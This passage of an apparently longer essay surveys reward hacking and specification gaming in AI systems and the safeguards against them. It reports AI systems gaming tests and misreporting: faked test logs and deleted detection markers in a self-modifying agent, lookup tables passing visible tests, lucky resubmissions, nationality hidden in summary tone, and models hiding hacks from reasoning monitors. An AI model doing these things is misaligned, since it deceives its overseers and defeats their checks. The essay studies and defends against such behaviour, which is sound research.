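Experts may also be wrong about which new ideas will turn out to matter. Citations are one measure of how ideas fare later, and the LessWrong post *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* tested how well 2025 models could predict how quickly papers would gather them. The post concludes that the models' taste was not superhuman, without firmly calling it worse than human. Giving the models a longer summary of each paper's methods instead of its core idea did not help much. Yang and Shi cite a 2026 study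 by Jiang in which ideas that judges rated more novel tended to do worse in hindsight.

A reward based on citations would not be limited to the taste of a few raters. But citations arrive long after the idea, and they depend on how fashionable the topic is and how well known the paper's authors are. An idea that nobody pursued has no citations, even if it was good.

The two performance tables allow a quicker comparison with the facts. Yang and Shi ask a panel of language models how likely each claim is, and adjust the answers to fit how often such claims are true. They then calculate

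excess truth = (T₁ − π₁) + (T₂ − π₂) + …,

where *T* is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, and π is the panel's adjusted probability. A claim that the panel considers 30% likely adds 0.7 if it is true and subtracts 0.3 if it is false. One that the panel considers 95% likely adds only 0.05 if true and subtracts 0.95 if false. If the panel's probabilities were exactly right, a claim of either kind would add nothing on average. A model therefore gains only by recognising when the panel is wrong.

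An automated search using a related measure of surprising truths had found a simple way to select claims. Claude Sonnet writes 30 claims, then keeps ten in a separate step. Sonnet is asked for claims that it considers at least 55% likely but expects other models to consider less than 50% likely. On NAS-Bench-201, this raised the excess truth of each set of ten by 1.77, compared with asking for ten claims directly. The share of true claims rose slightly, from 79% to 83%. Keeping the ten claims that seemed most likely to be true brought no such gain.

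This is the best evidence here that a language model's judgement can improve without letting more false claims through. It comes from only one model and one table, and about ten recurring claims produced much of the gain. When Yang and Shi replaced the panel's probabilities with Sonnet's own and accounted for the repeated claims, the gain was no longer statistically clear. It is also unclear whether Sonnet followed the instructions, because the claims it kept were less likely than those it rejected to be ones it had separately rated at 55% or more.

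Excess truth also measures only whether a claim is true and unexpected, so an unexpected fact about how fast a loosened pipe drips would earn as much as one that saves a row of servers. The calculation also requires knowing whether each claim is true. The two tables already contain that information, but for most new ideas, someone has to run the experiment first.

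## What happens when only the result is rewarded and the route is left free?

A system can try out its ideas and earn reward for the results instead of relying on a judge. The designer measures an outcome that matters and leaves the method open, as DeepMind did when it rewarded AlphaGo only for winning.

Suppose the operator of the data centre drops the list of faults and takes one point from the maintenance agent for every hour that a server is down. Left alone, the dead fan would have caused 10 server-hours of downtime and the coolant leak 40, while loosening a sound pipe causes 2. The agent then gains 5 points per hour of work by replacing the fan and 8 by sealing the leak, but loses 2 by loosening and tightening the pipe. These rewards rank the three actions correctly, although the operator thought of neither leaks nor staged repairs.

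But an outcome reward can credit any solution to an unforeseen problem only if the problem changes the number being measured. If the leak only drips onto a walkway where someone may slip, or weakens a beam that will fail in ten years, sealing it earns no reward. An outcome reward also rewards every other way of improving that number, including switching off the monitor that counts the hours.

### Ingenuity and gaming come from the same search

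*Specification gaming*, a DeepMind post by Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), describes how the ingenuity that helps an algorithm find new solutions also helps it game its reward. In one example, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over, which raised that face without stacking the blocks. Move 37, one of AlphaGo's surprising moves against Lee Sedol, came from the same kind of search for a higher reward. The post places the two behaviors on one spectrum, according to how well the designer specified the task, and adds that "we don't have an objective way to distinguish between them". Krakovna and colleagues expect specification to matter more as algorithms improve, because a stronger one may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would miss.

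Researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures had long swapped such stories. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects and fact-checks their first-hand accounts. One concerns Charles Ofria, who studied small self-copying programs and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. After each mutation, his system measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it copied faster than its parent. The rates held steady for a while, then rose again. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received them. Ofria then varied the inputs, which helped, but some programs began to copy faster only part of the time, so they sometimes passed the test by chance.

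### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, combines this kind of evolution with language models. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, used it to look for mathematical objects with extreme properties, such as the densest packing of some shape. It works in four steps:

1. The user supplies a simple starting program and a scoring program.
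2. A language model writes altered versions of the programs that have scored best so far.
3. The scoring program runs each version and gives it a number.
4. The higher-scoring versions become the starting points for the next round.

The evolved programs are usually search methods that get a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far, instead of writing down an object directly. One slow call to the language model can therefore lead to millions of fast trials.

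According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), the mathematicians tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It slightly improved the best known solution on 23, equalled it on 36 and fell short on the rest. Gómez-Serrano thought an expert in the relevant field could have obtained any one of these results in a few months, while his team needed a day or two. Google DeepMind (2026) has since reported that the system helped solve problems posed by Paul Erdős and improved bounds on Ramsey numbers.

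AlphaEvolve also exploited flaws in the scoring programs. Some problems require a function that is never negative, but a program can check its values at only finitely many points. If it checks every hundredth between 0 and 1, the function cos(200πx) passes because it equals 1 at each of those points, even though it equals −1 halfway between them. In another case, the mathematicians wanted a polygon in which every corner is equally far from four others, but their first scoring program accepted distances that were only approximately equal. AlphaEvolve could score well on such problems with degenerate shapes that didn't solve the intended problem.

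Mathematicians can repair these flaws because they know exactly what the problem requires, but the repairs take effort. Georgiev and colleagues say that preparing a problem usually takes a few hours at most. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, describes experts who spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and rewards that led the system to valid solutions.

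Users also don't leave the route entirely free. On one problem about small sets of points, AlphaEvolve at first found only sets much larger than the best known. When the mathematicians said in the prompt that a smaller size was possible, without explaining how to reach it, the system immediately found much better sets and eventually came close to the known bound. The scores also had to guide the search. For a problem about cylinders that all touch one another, a score based on the distances between them worked better than a count of how many touched, because the distances also showed when a failed attempt was getting closer to a solution.

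### Agents that rewrite their own code

The same approach can improve the search system itself. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes a coding agent that edits its own program. The language model stays fixed, but the agent can change the code around it, such as its tools for editing files. The system tests each altered agent's programming skill and adds the agent to an archive, from which it picks agents to alter next.

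On SWE-bench, a set of real software problems from GitHub, the score rose from 20% to 50%. Some ancestors of the best agent had scored lower than their parents, and performance was worse without the archive. This is Lehman and Stanley's stepping-stone argument, applied to a search that still rewards results. The improvements also helped when Sakana AI swapped in other language models, and an agent selected on Python tasks did better in other programming languages.

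In some runs, the system also wrote a fake log showing that its code had passed tests it had never run, then relied on the log as if it were real. The researchers then rewarded the system for reducing such false reports, which they detected using special markers. Many of its solutions addressed the problem, but others deleted the markers despite explicit instructions not to, and in one case this earned a perfect score. Deleting the markers was reward tampering because it removed the information the reward depended on. The researchers caught it because the archive records every change to the code.

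*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that can edit even its procedure for proposing improvements. The paper reports gains on held-out tasks in reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots. What the system learned about improving itself in those two fields also helped it produce better agents for grading mathematics. But the researchers kept the evaluation fixed throughout, and they do not take their results as evidence of unlimited or accelerating self-improvement.

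### Running the experiments

Research ideas that sound good may fail when someone tries them, so Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, built a system that turns a written idea into code, runs it and returns the score. Language models proposed ways to improve a method for training a small model to solve mathematics problems, and ways to train a small language model to a given standard in less time. The search split its proposals between variations on earlier successes and new ideas.

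| Task | Starting method | Best method from the search | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in mathematics (higher is better) | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| Training time (lower is better) | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

The human result in mathematics came from the best student in a Stanford course, and the human time came from a public contest. Si and colleagues did not test whether the winning ideas work on larger models or other data.

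The second task also had exploits. A language model learns by predicting the next word, or part of a word, so it must not have access to that word in advance. During early development, several ideas changed the model in ways that gave it access to later words, which made its predictions look far better than they were. The researchers then wrote a check that makes the model predict one step at a time.

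### The best result or the best average

Si and colleagues also trained a language model to propose ideas, using the measured results as the reward. On the mathematics task, the average accuracy of its ideas rose from 25.3% to 34.3%, counting failed runs as zero, but the best idea in each round did not improve. On the other task, the model proposed one of two common changes in 51 of 128 ideas at the start and in 119 of 128 near the end. Ideas that followed longer reasoning more often failed to run, which the researchers suspect pushed training towards simple ideas. A penalty for similar ideas brought no clear gain in early trials.

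Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average reward, which suits an agent that has to do its job well every day, but a discovery needs to happen only once. Suppose one way of generating ideas always improves the result by 2 points, while another improves it by 50 points one time in a hundred and otherwise not at all. The safe way averages 2 points and the risky way 0.5, so ordinary training favours the safe one. Yet in 500 attempts, the risky way has a better than 99% chance of producing at least one 50-point improvement.

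Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, changed the training objective to suit. Their method, TTT-Discover, keeps training a language model while it works on a single problem. In the notation of *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026), which builds on the method, the objective for a given starting solution is

J = (1/β) × log E[exp(β × R)],

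where R is the reward for an attempt, E is the average over attempts, and β sets how much the highest rewards count. When β is close to zero, J is the average reward. As β grows, J approaches the maximum.

| β | Value of the safe way | Value of the risky way |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 2 | 0.65 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 9.1 |
| Very large | 2 | 50 |

TTT-Discover uses a parameter, β, to set how strongly training favors high-scoring attempts. If β is 0.1, an attempt worth 50 points gets about 60 times the average weight, and a failed attempt gets 0.4 times the average. A large β makes early training unstable, but a small β later in training gives slightly better solutions too little extra weight. TTT-Discover therefore adjusts β for each starting solution.

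It also changes how the system chooses which earlier solution to build on. The usual rule ranks solutions by their descendants' average score, with a bonus for solutions the system has rarely tried. Yuksekgonul and colleagues use the best descendant's score instead of the average. If one solution has led to scores of 3, 3 and 3, and another to 0, 0 and 8, their rule ranks the second higher, other things being equal.

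The method produced 25,600 candidate solutions per problem for about $500. In a competition to write fast code for graphics processors, its best program took 2,198 microseconds on one type of chip, compared with 4,531 for the best human entry. On another chip, the times were 1,161 and 1,371. The method also lowered a bound in a problem posed by Erdős from 0.380924 to 0.380876. The researchers reported every problem they tried, and the method set a new record on almost all of them.

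Accurate measurement matters more when the formula favours the maximum. If the rare 50-point result comes from a bug in the scoring program, the formula gives it the same extra weight as a breakthrough. Favouring the maximum also rewards luck. If a system scores 150 equally good methods, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points, the top score will be about 5 points too high on average.

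### Automated alignment researchers

Both issues arose when Anthropic set agents to work on AI safety. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten kinds of bad behaviour that existing benchmarks can measure, such as deception and agreeing with whatever a user believes. For each, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 proposed ways to retrain a small model, with about 30 minutes of training per attempt and up to 48 hours in all.

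The researchers scored agents on the share of the gap to perfect behaviour that their method closed on each of three to five benchmarks. They combined these shares using the geometric mean, which multiplies n shares together and takes the nth root. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on the third, the ordinary average is 53%, but the geometric mean is zero. This discourages methods that work on only some of the benchmarks. The researchers disqualified any method that noticeably damaged the model's general abilities.

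Anthropic reports that the agents closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the behaviour. The leading method for each behaviour also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Most gains persisted in Petri, an automated audit that tests a model in simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. When agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

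Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. These ideas covered seven of the ten behaviours, and the agents found a better method for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' score was the best from roughly 150 attempts.

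They found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score. Others imitated the format of a benchmark or disguised a forbidden plan, and some did more than one of these. Only one cheating attempt, a lucky resubmission, reached the top three for its behaviour.

Requiring novelty as well had mixed effects. When the agents could pursue only ideas that an LLM judge considered novel, the winning method did much better on power seeking in the Petri audit but worse on excessive agreement. Requiring novelty also would not have directed the agents to a failure that lacks a benchmark. Chen and colleagues point out that some dangerous failures may be too new or too rare to have a benchmark, which leaves such agents with no score to improve.

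### Does the gain survive a measurement the system never met?

The checks in that study suggest a way to tell an insight from an exploit after the fact. The designer rewards one measurement, keeps another out of the system's reach, and sees whether the gain appears in both. For example, evaluating cos(200πx) at a few random points would soon show that it can be negative.

In *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (2026), researchers at Weco AI applied this comparison to thousands of runs. In some tasks, agents had to speed up kernels, which are small programs for graphics processors. They could see how fast each kernel ran by itself, but not whether it sped up the training of a complete model. The other tasks were optimisation puzzles, such as packing and scheduling, where agents could see their scores on some test cases but not on the full set. The researchers counted a run as reward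 hacking if the visible score improved and the hidden one did not, which happened in 73.8% of the kernel runs and 46.8% of the puzzle runs.

More searching widened the gap between visible and real gains. In *SpecBench*, which reprints the study in full, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) give the figures for kernels. The share of tasks with a visible gain exceeded the share with a real gain by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 after 100. They suggest that the search finds most of the real improvements in its early steps, and later increasingly selects changes that raise only the visible score.

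*SpecBench* has 30 programming tasks, ranging from a small data reader to an operating system. The visible tests check one feature at a time, while the hidden tests combine features that the written instructions already require. In the clearest exploit, the agent was asked to write a compiler, which translates programs into machine code. It instead stored the expected outputs of the visible test programs in a 2,900-line table and looked up the answers. This passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The same search had earlier produced a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search selected the table because only the visible score counted.

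Most of the gaps had more ordinary causes. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones because its features worked separately but not together. Deliberate exploits were rare, and stronger models tended to have smaller gaps. So a gap shows that a gain is not real or not general, but not that the system cheated. Similarly, a genuinely faster kernel may not speed up training if most of the time is spent on something else.

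Selecting agents by visible scores does not always make reward hacking worse. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), agents rewrote the code around their language models, and the system selected them by a numerical score. The researchers tested successive agents on 38 combinations of kernel and training task not used for selection. Reward hacking declined from one generation to the next, though the researchers did not identify which changes caused the decline.

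### Where the hidden measurement fails

A hidden test can miss the same faults as the visible one. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues also examined a compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had built under human supervision, using a standard collection of more than 900 test programs. The compiler passed the whole collection but only 83.3% of the hidden tests in *SpecBench*. Nearly all the failures involved invalid programs that a compiler should reject. The standard collection contained only valid programs, so finding the fault required someone to think of testing invalid ones. Holding back half of the collection as a hidden test would not have revealed it.

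The maintenance agent's staged repair would also pass a hidden pressure test. To expose it, the hidden test has to measure something else, such as the state of the pipe before the agent arrived.

A hidden measurement also becomes less reliable with repeated use. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an earlier Anthropic project by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. The score was the share of the strong model's potential improvement that a method recovered. Two researchers reached 0.23 in seven days, and nine agents reached 0.97 in five. The agents never saw the correct answers to the held-out test, but they could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Some used this to try many random starting points and keep the luckiest. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on a much larger model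 with Anthropic's production systems, it gained half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect they had not adapted it well.

A test can become less reliable when researchers use it to choose between methods, even if the agents never see it. Chen and colleagues used their held-out benchmark to decide which methods to carry forward to the audits and the larger models. They therefore count it as part of the selection for those comparisons and rely on the Petri audit, which they did not use to choose anything.

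Some systems may detect the test, as Ofria's programs did when they stopped copying themselves. A hidden test is most informative when the system cannot tell it from normal use, but this becomes harder to arrange as systems learn more about how people evaluate them.

The test can also reject a real insight if it is too strict. TTT-Discover's fastest program for one chip might be slow on another, but that doesn't matter if the user owns only the first. A mathematical construction can settle the one case it was built for without helping with any other. The designer therefore has to decide which changes in conditions a good solution should still work under, which may not be obvious for a new kind of solution.

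Much valuable work has no outcome that can be measured, even in secret. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that research on AI safety includes many vaguely defined tasks whose results are hard to judge. A research programme could produce a convincing case that a new system is safe, with errors that neither the agents nor the people checking their work notice. Adding another benchmark helps only if someone knows what it should measure. The operator has the same problem with the beam that will fail in ten years, because a second count of server-hours would not reveal it either.

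## Which safeguards stop the gaming, and how much invention do they cost?

A hidden measurement can reveal an exploit after training, and a small penalty can stop one that the designer already knows about, such as Metoyer's reset action. An open-ended reward also needs protection from exploits that nobody has thought of. Most safeguards against unforeseen exploits withhold reward from anything the overseer does not understand or has not seen before, including some of the solutions the reward was meant to encourage.

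### Approval before the fact

When the maintenance agent loosens a sound pipe, it earns nothing at that moment. It learns to do so because training credits the loosening with the bonus that follows when it tightens the pipe again. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this multi-step reward hacking, in which at least two steps are needed and neither is enough alone. Their method, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, cuts the link between the steps:

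1. The agent takes one step, such as an action or a turn in a conversation.
2. An overseer, who may be a person or a model, estimates how useful the step will be for the rest of the task, without waiting to see what it leads to.
3. The designer adds this approval to whatever reward the step earned immediately.
4. Training makes the step more or less likely according to that sum alone.

The difference lies in what training credits to the first step:

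ordinary reinforcement learning: r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

MONA: r₁ + approval₁

If new repairs earn a 15-point bonus and rewards are not discounted, ordinary training credits the loosening with 15 points. MONA credits it only with the overseer's approval, and an engineer has no reason to approve of loosening a sound pipe.

The same rule applies to good plans. Suppose the agent detects a faint change in a pump's hum. The best response is to stop the pump now, which loses 5 points, and replace a bearing tomorrow, which earns 40. Ordinary training credits stopping the pump with 35 points. Under MONA, an engineer who understands the hum might give that step an approval of 30, so the credit is 25 and the agent learns the plan. If the engineer doesn't see why the hum matters, the approval is zero and the credit is −5. Training then discourages the agent from stopping the pump, so it never gets to replace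 the bearing. This happens even though the agent was right, because the calculation leaves out the 40 points from the repair.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings, giving both the same rewards in each. In one, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. In the first step, the model earned reward for correct tests, even if they were too simple. Ordinary training taught the model to write tests that all had the same answer, which made the code trivial. The resulting model scored higher than the MONA model on the training reward but lower on a separate set of good tests.

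In the second setting, a model summarised loan applications, then decided on each loan from its own summary. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality in the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of the summary, for example by describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA model did not do this, and its decisions stayed the same when the researchers changed the nationality.

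The third was a grid world where the agent earns a point for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees this, so an agent that first blocks the camera can score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the published data that the ordinary agent gamed the reward in 91.5% of episodes and did what the designers intended in 7.7%. With MONA, the figures were 0% and 99.9%. But the approval in this test came from a policy that already behaved as intended, so the result shows that MONA can steer an agent towards a solution the overseer knows. It doesn't show whether MONA leaves room for solutions the overseer hasn't thought of.

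Heath then replaced the ideal approval with approval from a model trained on examples. The best version still never gamed the reward, but it did the intended task in only 11.9% of episodes. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original study. Heath also points out that an agent that fails at everything has no chance to game the reward.

### Approval that depends on results

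Letting the overseer see what happens next, to improve its estimates, can bring back the gaming. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model finish each application and used the result as the approval for the summary. The model in training learned to write summaries whose tone swayed the frozen copy.

The MONA paper ranks ways of giving approval from safest to least safe. In the safest, the overseer approves only steps that would help with the overseer's own plan. A less restrictive overseer approves any step that looks useful, which allows the agent to exceed the overseer's skill, since people can often recognise a good plan that they could not have made. An overseer can also consult a prediction market, but traders might notice that a summary secretly encodes an applicant's nationality and bid it up because it will lead to high reward. In the least safe, the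 overseer bases approval on the full observed outcome, and MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

Farquhar and colleagues say that AlphaGo's Move 37, which at first looked like a blunder to top players, would be difficult or impossible to learn under MONA. They accept this loss where nobody can trust the outcome measure, and in early 2025 they did not recommend the method for the systems of the time. An agent could recover some inventions by explaining each step before the overseer judges it, but this also gives the agent a reason to be persuasive rather than right. MONA also does nothing against exploits that fit in a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that stored the expected answers.

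### Penalties for the unfamiliar

A reward model is most likely to be wrong about answers unlike those it learned from. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, therefore turn the curiosity bonus upside down. As in random network distillation, a second network learns to reproduce a fixed one's output, but here the fixed network is part of the reward model, and the designer subtracts the error instead of adding it:

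cautious score = reward model's score − λ × prediction error,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. If λ is 1, an answer with a score of 2 and an error of 1.5 gets 0.5, and loses to an answer with a score of 1.2 and an error of 0.2.

The researchers had a small language model write up to 512 answers to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. They trained the second network only on answers to GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

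| How the answer was chosen from 512 | Correct on GSM8K | Correct on harder mathematics | Correct on mixed reasoning problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Familiarity alone | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |
| Both | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |

On GSM8K, the reward model alone did best, at 79.3%, when it had fewer answers to choose from. It did worse with more answers because there were more chances for a bad answer to score well. The penalty prevented most of this decline. On the other two sets, ignoring the reward model worked best.

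That result is less encouraging for invention. In one example, a long wrong answer that didn't use the required format fell from first place among 1,000 to 996th, while a short correct answer to another question, which did use the format, rose from 976th to first. Correct answers to school problems tend to look alike, so familiarity is a good guide to them. It may be a poor guide to a new kind of repair, which may not resemble either good or bad repairs.

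Yu and colleagues make a related objection to an earlier method, which keeps the whole range of chosen answers close to what the model usually writes. They find it too conservative because it rejects better answers that are slightly unusual. Their own method penalizes each answer separately for being unfamiliar. A high enough score can outweigh this penalty, but it still applies to good answers.

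### Pessimism that shrinks with evidence

The best reply to this objection is that the penalty should depend on how uncertain the system is about an action's value, not on how new the action is. Uncertainty can shrink when the agent investigates. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, give a formula for a reward model that outputs a range of possible rewards with probabilities instead of a single number:

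cautious reward = −β × log E[exp(−r/β)],

where E is the average over the possible rewards r. A very large β gives the ordinary average and a very small one gives the worst case. In between, the result is roughly the average minus the variance divided by 2β, so wider disagreement costs more.

Suppose the agent again considers −20, 20 and 60 points equally likely for sealing the leak. With β at 100, the cautious reward is 14.7, more than the 10 for replacing a fan, so the agent seals the leak. With β at 20, the cautious reward is −0.9, so the agent replaces the fan. But if the agent first checks the work schedule and finds that nobody is draining the pipe on purpose, only 20 and 60 remain possible, and the cautious reward rises to 31.3 with β still at 20. A fixed penalty for novelty would have stayed the same after the check.

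This calculation needs the right list of possible rewards, so someone still has to supply the missing evidence that a strange repair might be worth 60 or −20. Designers often train several reward models and treat disagreement among them as uncertainty. But if the models all learned from the same 5,000 labelled repairs, they may make the same mistake and show no disagreement.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reduces a reward when such models disagree or when human raters do. It reports 93.6% fewer cases of gaming in grid worlds. That is strong evidence that the method works against the exploits in those worlds, but a count of exploits doesn't measure how many good unexpected solutions the agent gave up.

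Caution at one stage of training may also fail to carry over to the next. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained three copies of a model, each under a different amount of pressure to stay close to its original behaviour, then trained each further on a learned reward. Copies that had been under more pressure scored higher on their measure of gaming (31, 43 and 146, from least to most pressure). They suggest this is because cautious training makes a model's answers less varied, but the three copies started the second stage with almost equally varied output. With only three settings and very noisy curves, the result is weak evidence against caution, but it does give some reason to doubt that more caution is always safer.

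### Verifiers that learn

Approval and pessimism restrict what the agent learns to do. Another approach doesn't restrict the agent but trains an opponent to find its mistakes. In Wu, Zhang and colleagues' *RLAC* (2026), one language model writes a text or program, and a second, the critic, predicts one specific fault in it. An external validator checks the prediction. If the fault is real, the critic earns 1 and the writer 0. Otherwise the rewards are reversed.

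The idea rests on a simple identity. If each requirement scores 1 when met and 0 when not, then

all requirements met = the lowest score among them.

A biography with 30 facts is fully correct only if its least reliable fact is correct. If a critic finds that fact, nobody has to check the other 29. For a computer program, nobody could check everything, because there are endless possible tests.

Wu and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter model write eight-sentence biographies, using Wikipedia as the standard of truth. Before training, 65.3% of its facts were correct. Training with a check of every fact raised this to 86.7% with about 439,000 checks, while RLAC reached 88.9% with about 77,000. Training with a conventional reward model, without fact checks, reached 72.3%. In programming, RLAC had the highest average scores among the methods compared while using 9% of the training data. The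 researchers also report that critics that keep learning work better than fixed ones.

This gives an inventive agent more freedom than MONA does, because nobody has to see the merit of a solution in advance, as long as the critic cannot find a fault that the validator confirms. But the validator has to be right. The writer could lose its reward for stating a true fact that Wikipedia lacks, and a critic can expose the maintenance agent's staged repair only if the validator has some record of the pipe's earlier state.

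A learning verifier and the system it judges may also adapt to each other until they share blind spots instead of removing them, as Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. If the critic never checks the pipe's earlier state, training won't discourage the agent from staging repairs or teach the critic to check.

### Appeals, archives and audits

A more elaborate design works like a court, letting the agent appeal when cheating is the only way to earn reward. For example, if the operator orders a new fan but there are no spares, the agent can get its 10 points only by falsifying the log. To appeal instead, it must submit a claim that someone can check, such as "the store has no fans of this type", and its estimate of the chance that a separate verifier will agree.

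The agent then loses points for a poor estimate:

penalty = (estimated chance − result)²,

where the result is 1 if the appeal succeeds and 0 if it fails. Suppose a doubtful appeal has a 60% chance of success. An agent that claims 90% loses 0.33 on average, while one that admits to 60% loses 0.24. Exaggeration therefore doesn't pay. An agent that never appeals would lose nothing at all, so the designer also has to plant some impossible tasks and ask for an estimate at random moments.

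Appeals also matter for invention because they are the only safeguard that lets a rejected solution be reconsidered. An agent could submit evidence that the verifier was wrong to reject a valid but unusual solution.

The design also keeps an archive of past exploits, which the verifier uses to build new tests. The agent can't see the archive, so to game the reward it has to find a trick that no earlier version was caught using. A more thorough, resource-intensive verifier also audits a random share of cases, including those that raise no suspicion. Without these audits, an exploit that fools the ordinary verifier would go unnoticed.

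Rare audits need large penalties to deter faked repairs. Suppose the operator awards 40 points for any unlisted repair and audits 2% of them, and an audit always detects a fake. Staging a repair takes one hour, so the penalty must exceed 1,710 points to make staging less rewarding than replacing fans, which earns 5 points an hour. A penalty that large can also deter genuine repairs if the auditor makes mistakes. If it condemns half of the genuine repairs it examines because they look strange, sealing the leak earns an average of 22.5 points for five hours' work, or 4.5 points an hour, so the agent goes back to replacing fans.

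Wu and colleagues' results support the learning critic, but the full combination of appeals, archive and audits is still only a proposal. The closest test of an archive comes from Salimi and colleagues, who chose a judge using proposals that had gamed earlier judges. The judge they chose was so strict that it also rejected most genuine matches.

### Paying later

AlphaGo could learn moves like Move 37 because its reward came at the end of the game. Delaying the reward can allow time to see whether an invention works or only appears to.

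Suppose the operator records how much coolant each circuit needs every month. A month after a repair, the agent earns one point for every three litres saved compared with the month before the repair.

| | Condition of the pipe after the repair | Litres added in the month before | Litres added in the month after | Points | Hours of work | Points per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B: finds and seals the leak | Tight | 120 | 0 | 40 | 5 | 8 |
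| C: loosens and tightens a pipe | Tight | 0 | 3 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| C, but lets the pipe drip for a month first | Tight | 120 | 0 | 40 | 1 | 40 |

B and C look the same in the log on the day of the repair. A month later, the coolant records show that C saved nothing and spilled three litres, so the operator can catch it without having anticipated staged repairs.

In the last row, an agent hides the exploit by loosening the pipe, letting it drip for a month and then sealing it. This produces the same records as a real leak and earns five times as much per hour. The delay makes the exploit slower and more damaging. An agent that tops up the coolant itself could also falsify the records, and a joint weakened by the staged repair might not fail until after the agent has received its points.

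MONA would block the patient version at the start, since no engineer would approve of loosening the pipe. But it also stops a reward that arrives a month later from reinforcing the steps that led to it. Counting that reward as approval would make approval depend on results, which is how gaming returned in the loan task. A designer cannot simply combine MONA with a delayed reward and keep the full benefit of both.

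Liang and colleagues propose showing raters the simulated consequences of a model's answers. The proposal targets flattery, which pleases a rater at first but looks worse once the consequences are known. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to deal with such single-step exploits in other ways, because feedback based on outcomes encourages multi-step exploits.

Waiting also means that feedback applies to an outdated policy. If training updates the agent once a day and a verdict takes 30 days, the policy being judged is 30 updates old. By then, the agent may have dropped the behaviour or repeated it hundreds of times. An immediate verdict avoids this delay but may be wrong. The operator could train a model on past verdicts to predict new ones early, but its predictions would be least reliable for kinds of repair absent from its training data, which are the kinds an open-ended reward is meant to encourage.

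### Penalising what the agent writes

Many language models reason in writing before they act, and sometimes openly discuss taking a shortcut. Penalising such passages to discourage cheating may make the cheating harder to detect. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), estimates the effect from a small training run that was not part of any production model. Words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but the share of hacks that it carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

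Hacking did not decline, and features of the solutions that usually accompany it became 26% more common. If the number of hacks rose at the same rate, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number the model did not mention rose from about 11 to about 46. In a similar run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty made the model mention them less often.

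A model may also conceal things without such a penalty. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues once reversed the monitor's reward by mistake, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality. The ordinarily trained model still didn't state nationality, but conveyed it covertly through the summary's tone. They suspect the model already tended to avoid the subject before training.

The penalty doesn't necessarily stop the agent from inventing, but it damages the evidence people need to recognise an invention. Written reasoning might show whether the maintenance agent traced a real leak or loosened the pipe itself. If training teaches the agent to leave this out, the operator again has only the tight pipe to judge by.

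### Exploits stopped and inventions lost

| Safeguard | Exploits stopped | Inventions lost |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before the outcome (MONA) | Those that need several steps, if the overseer sees no merit in the early ones | Plans whose merit the overseer cannot see in advance |
| Penalty for unfamiliar behaviour | Those unlike the examples the reward model learned from | Good solutions that look unusual |
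| Pessimism in proportion to uncertainty | Those whose value the system knows it is unsure about | Ideas that the agent cannot investigate safely or cheaply |
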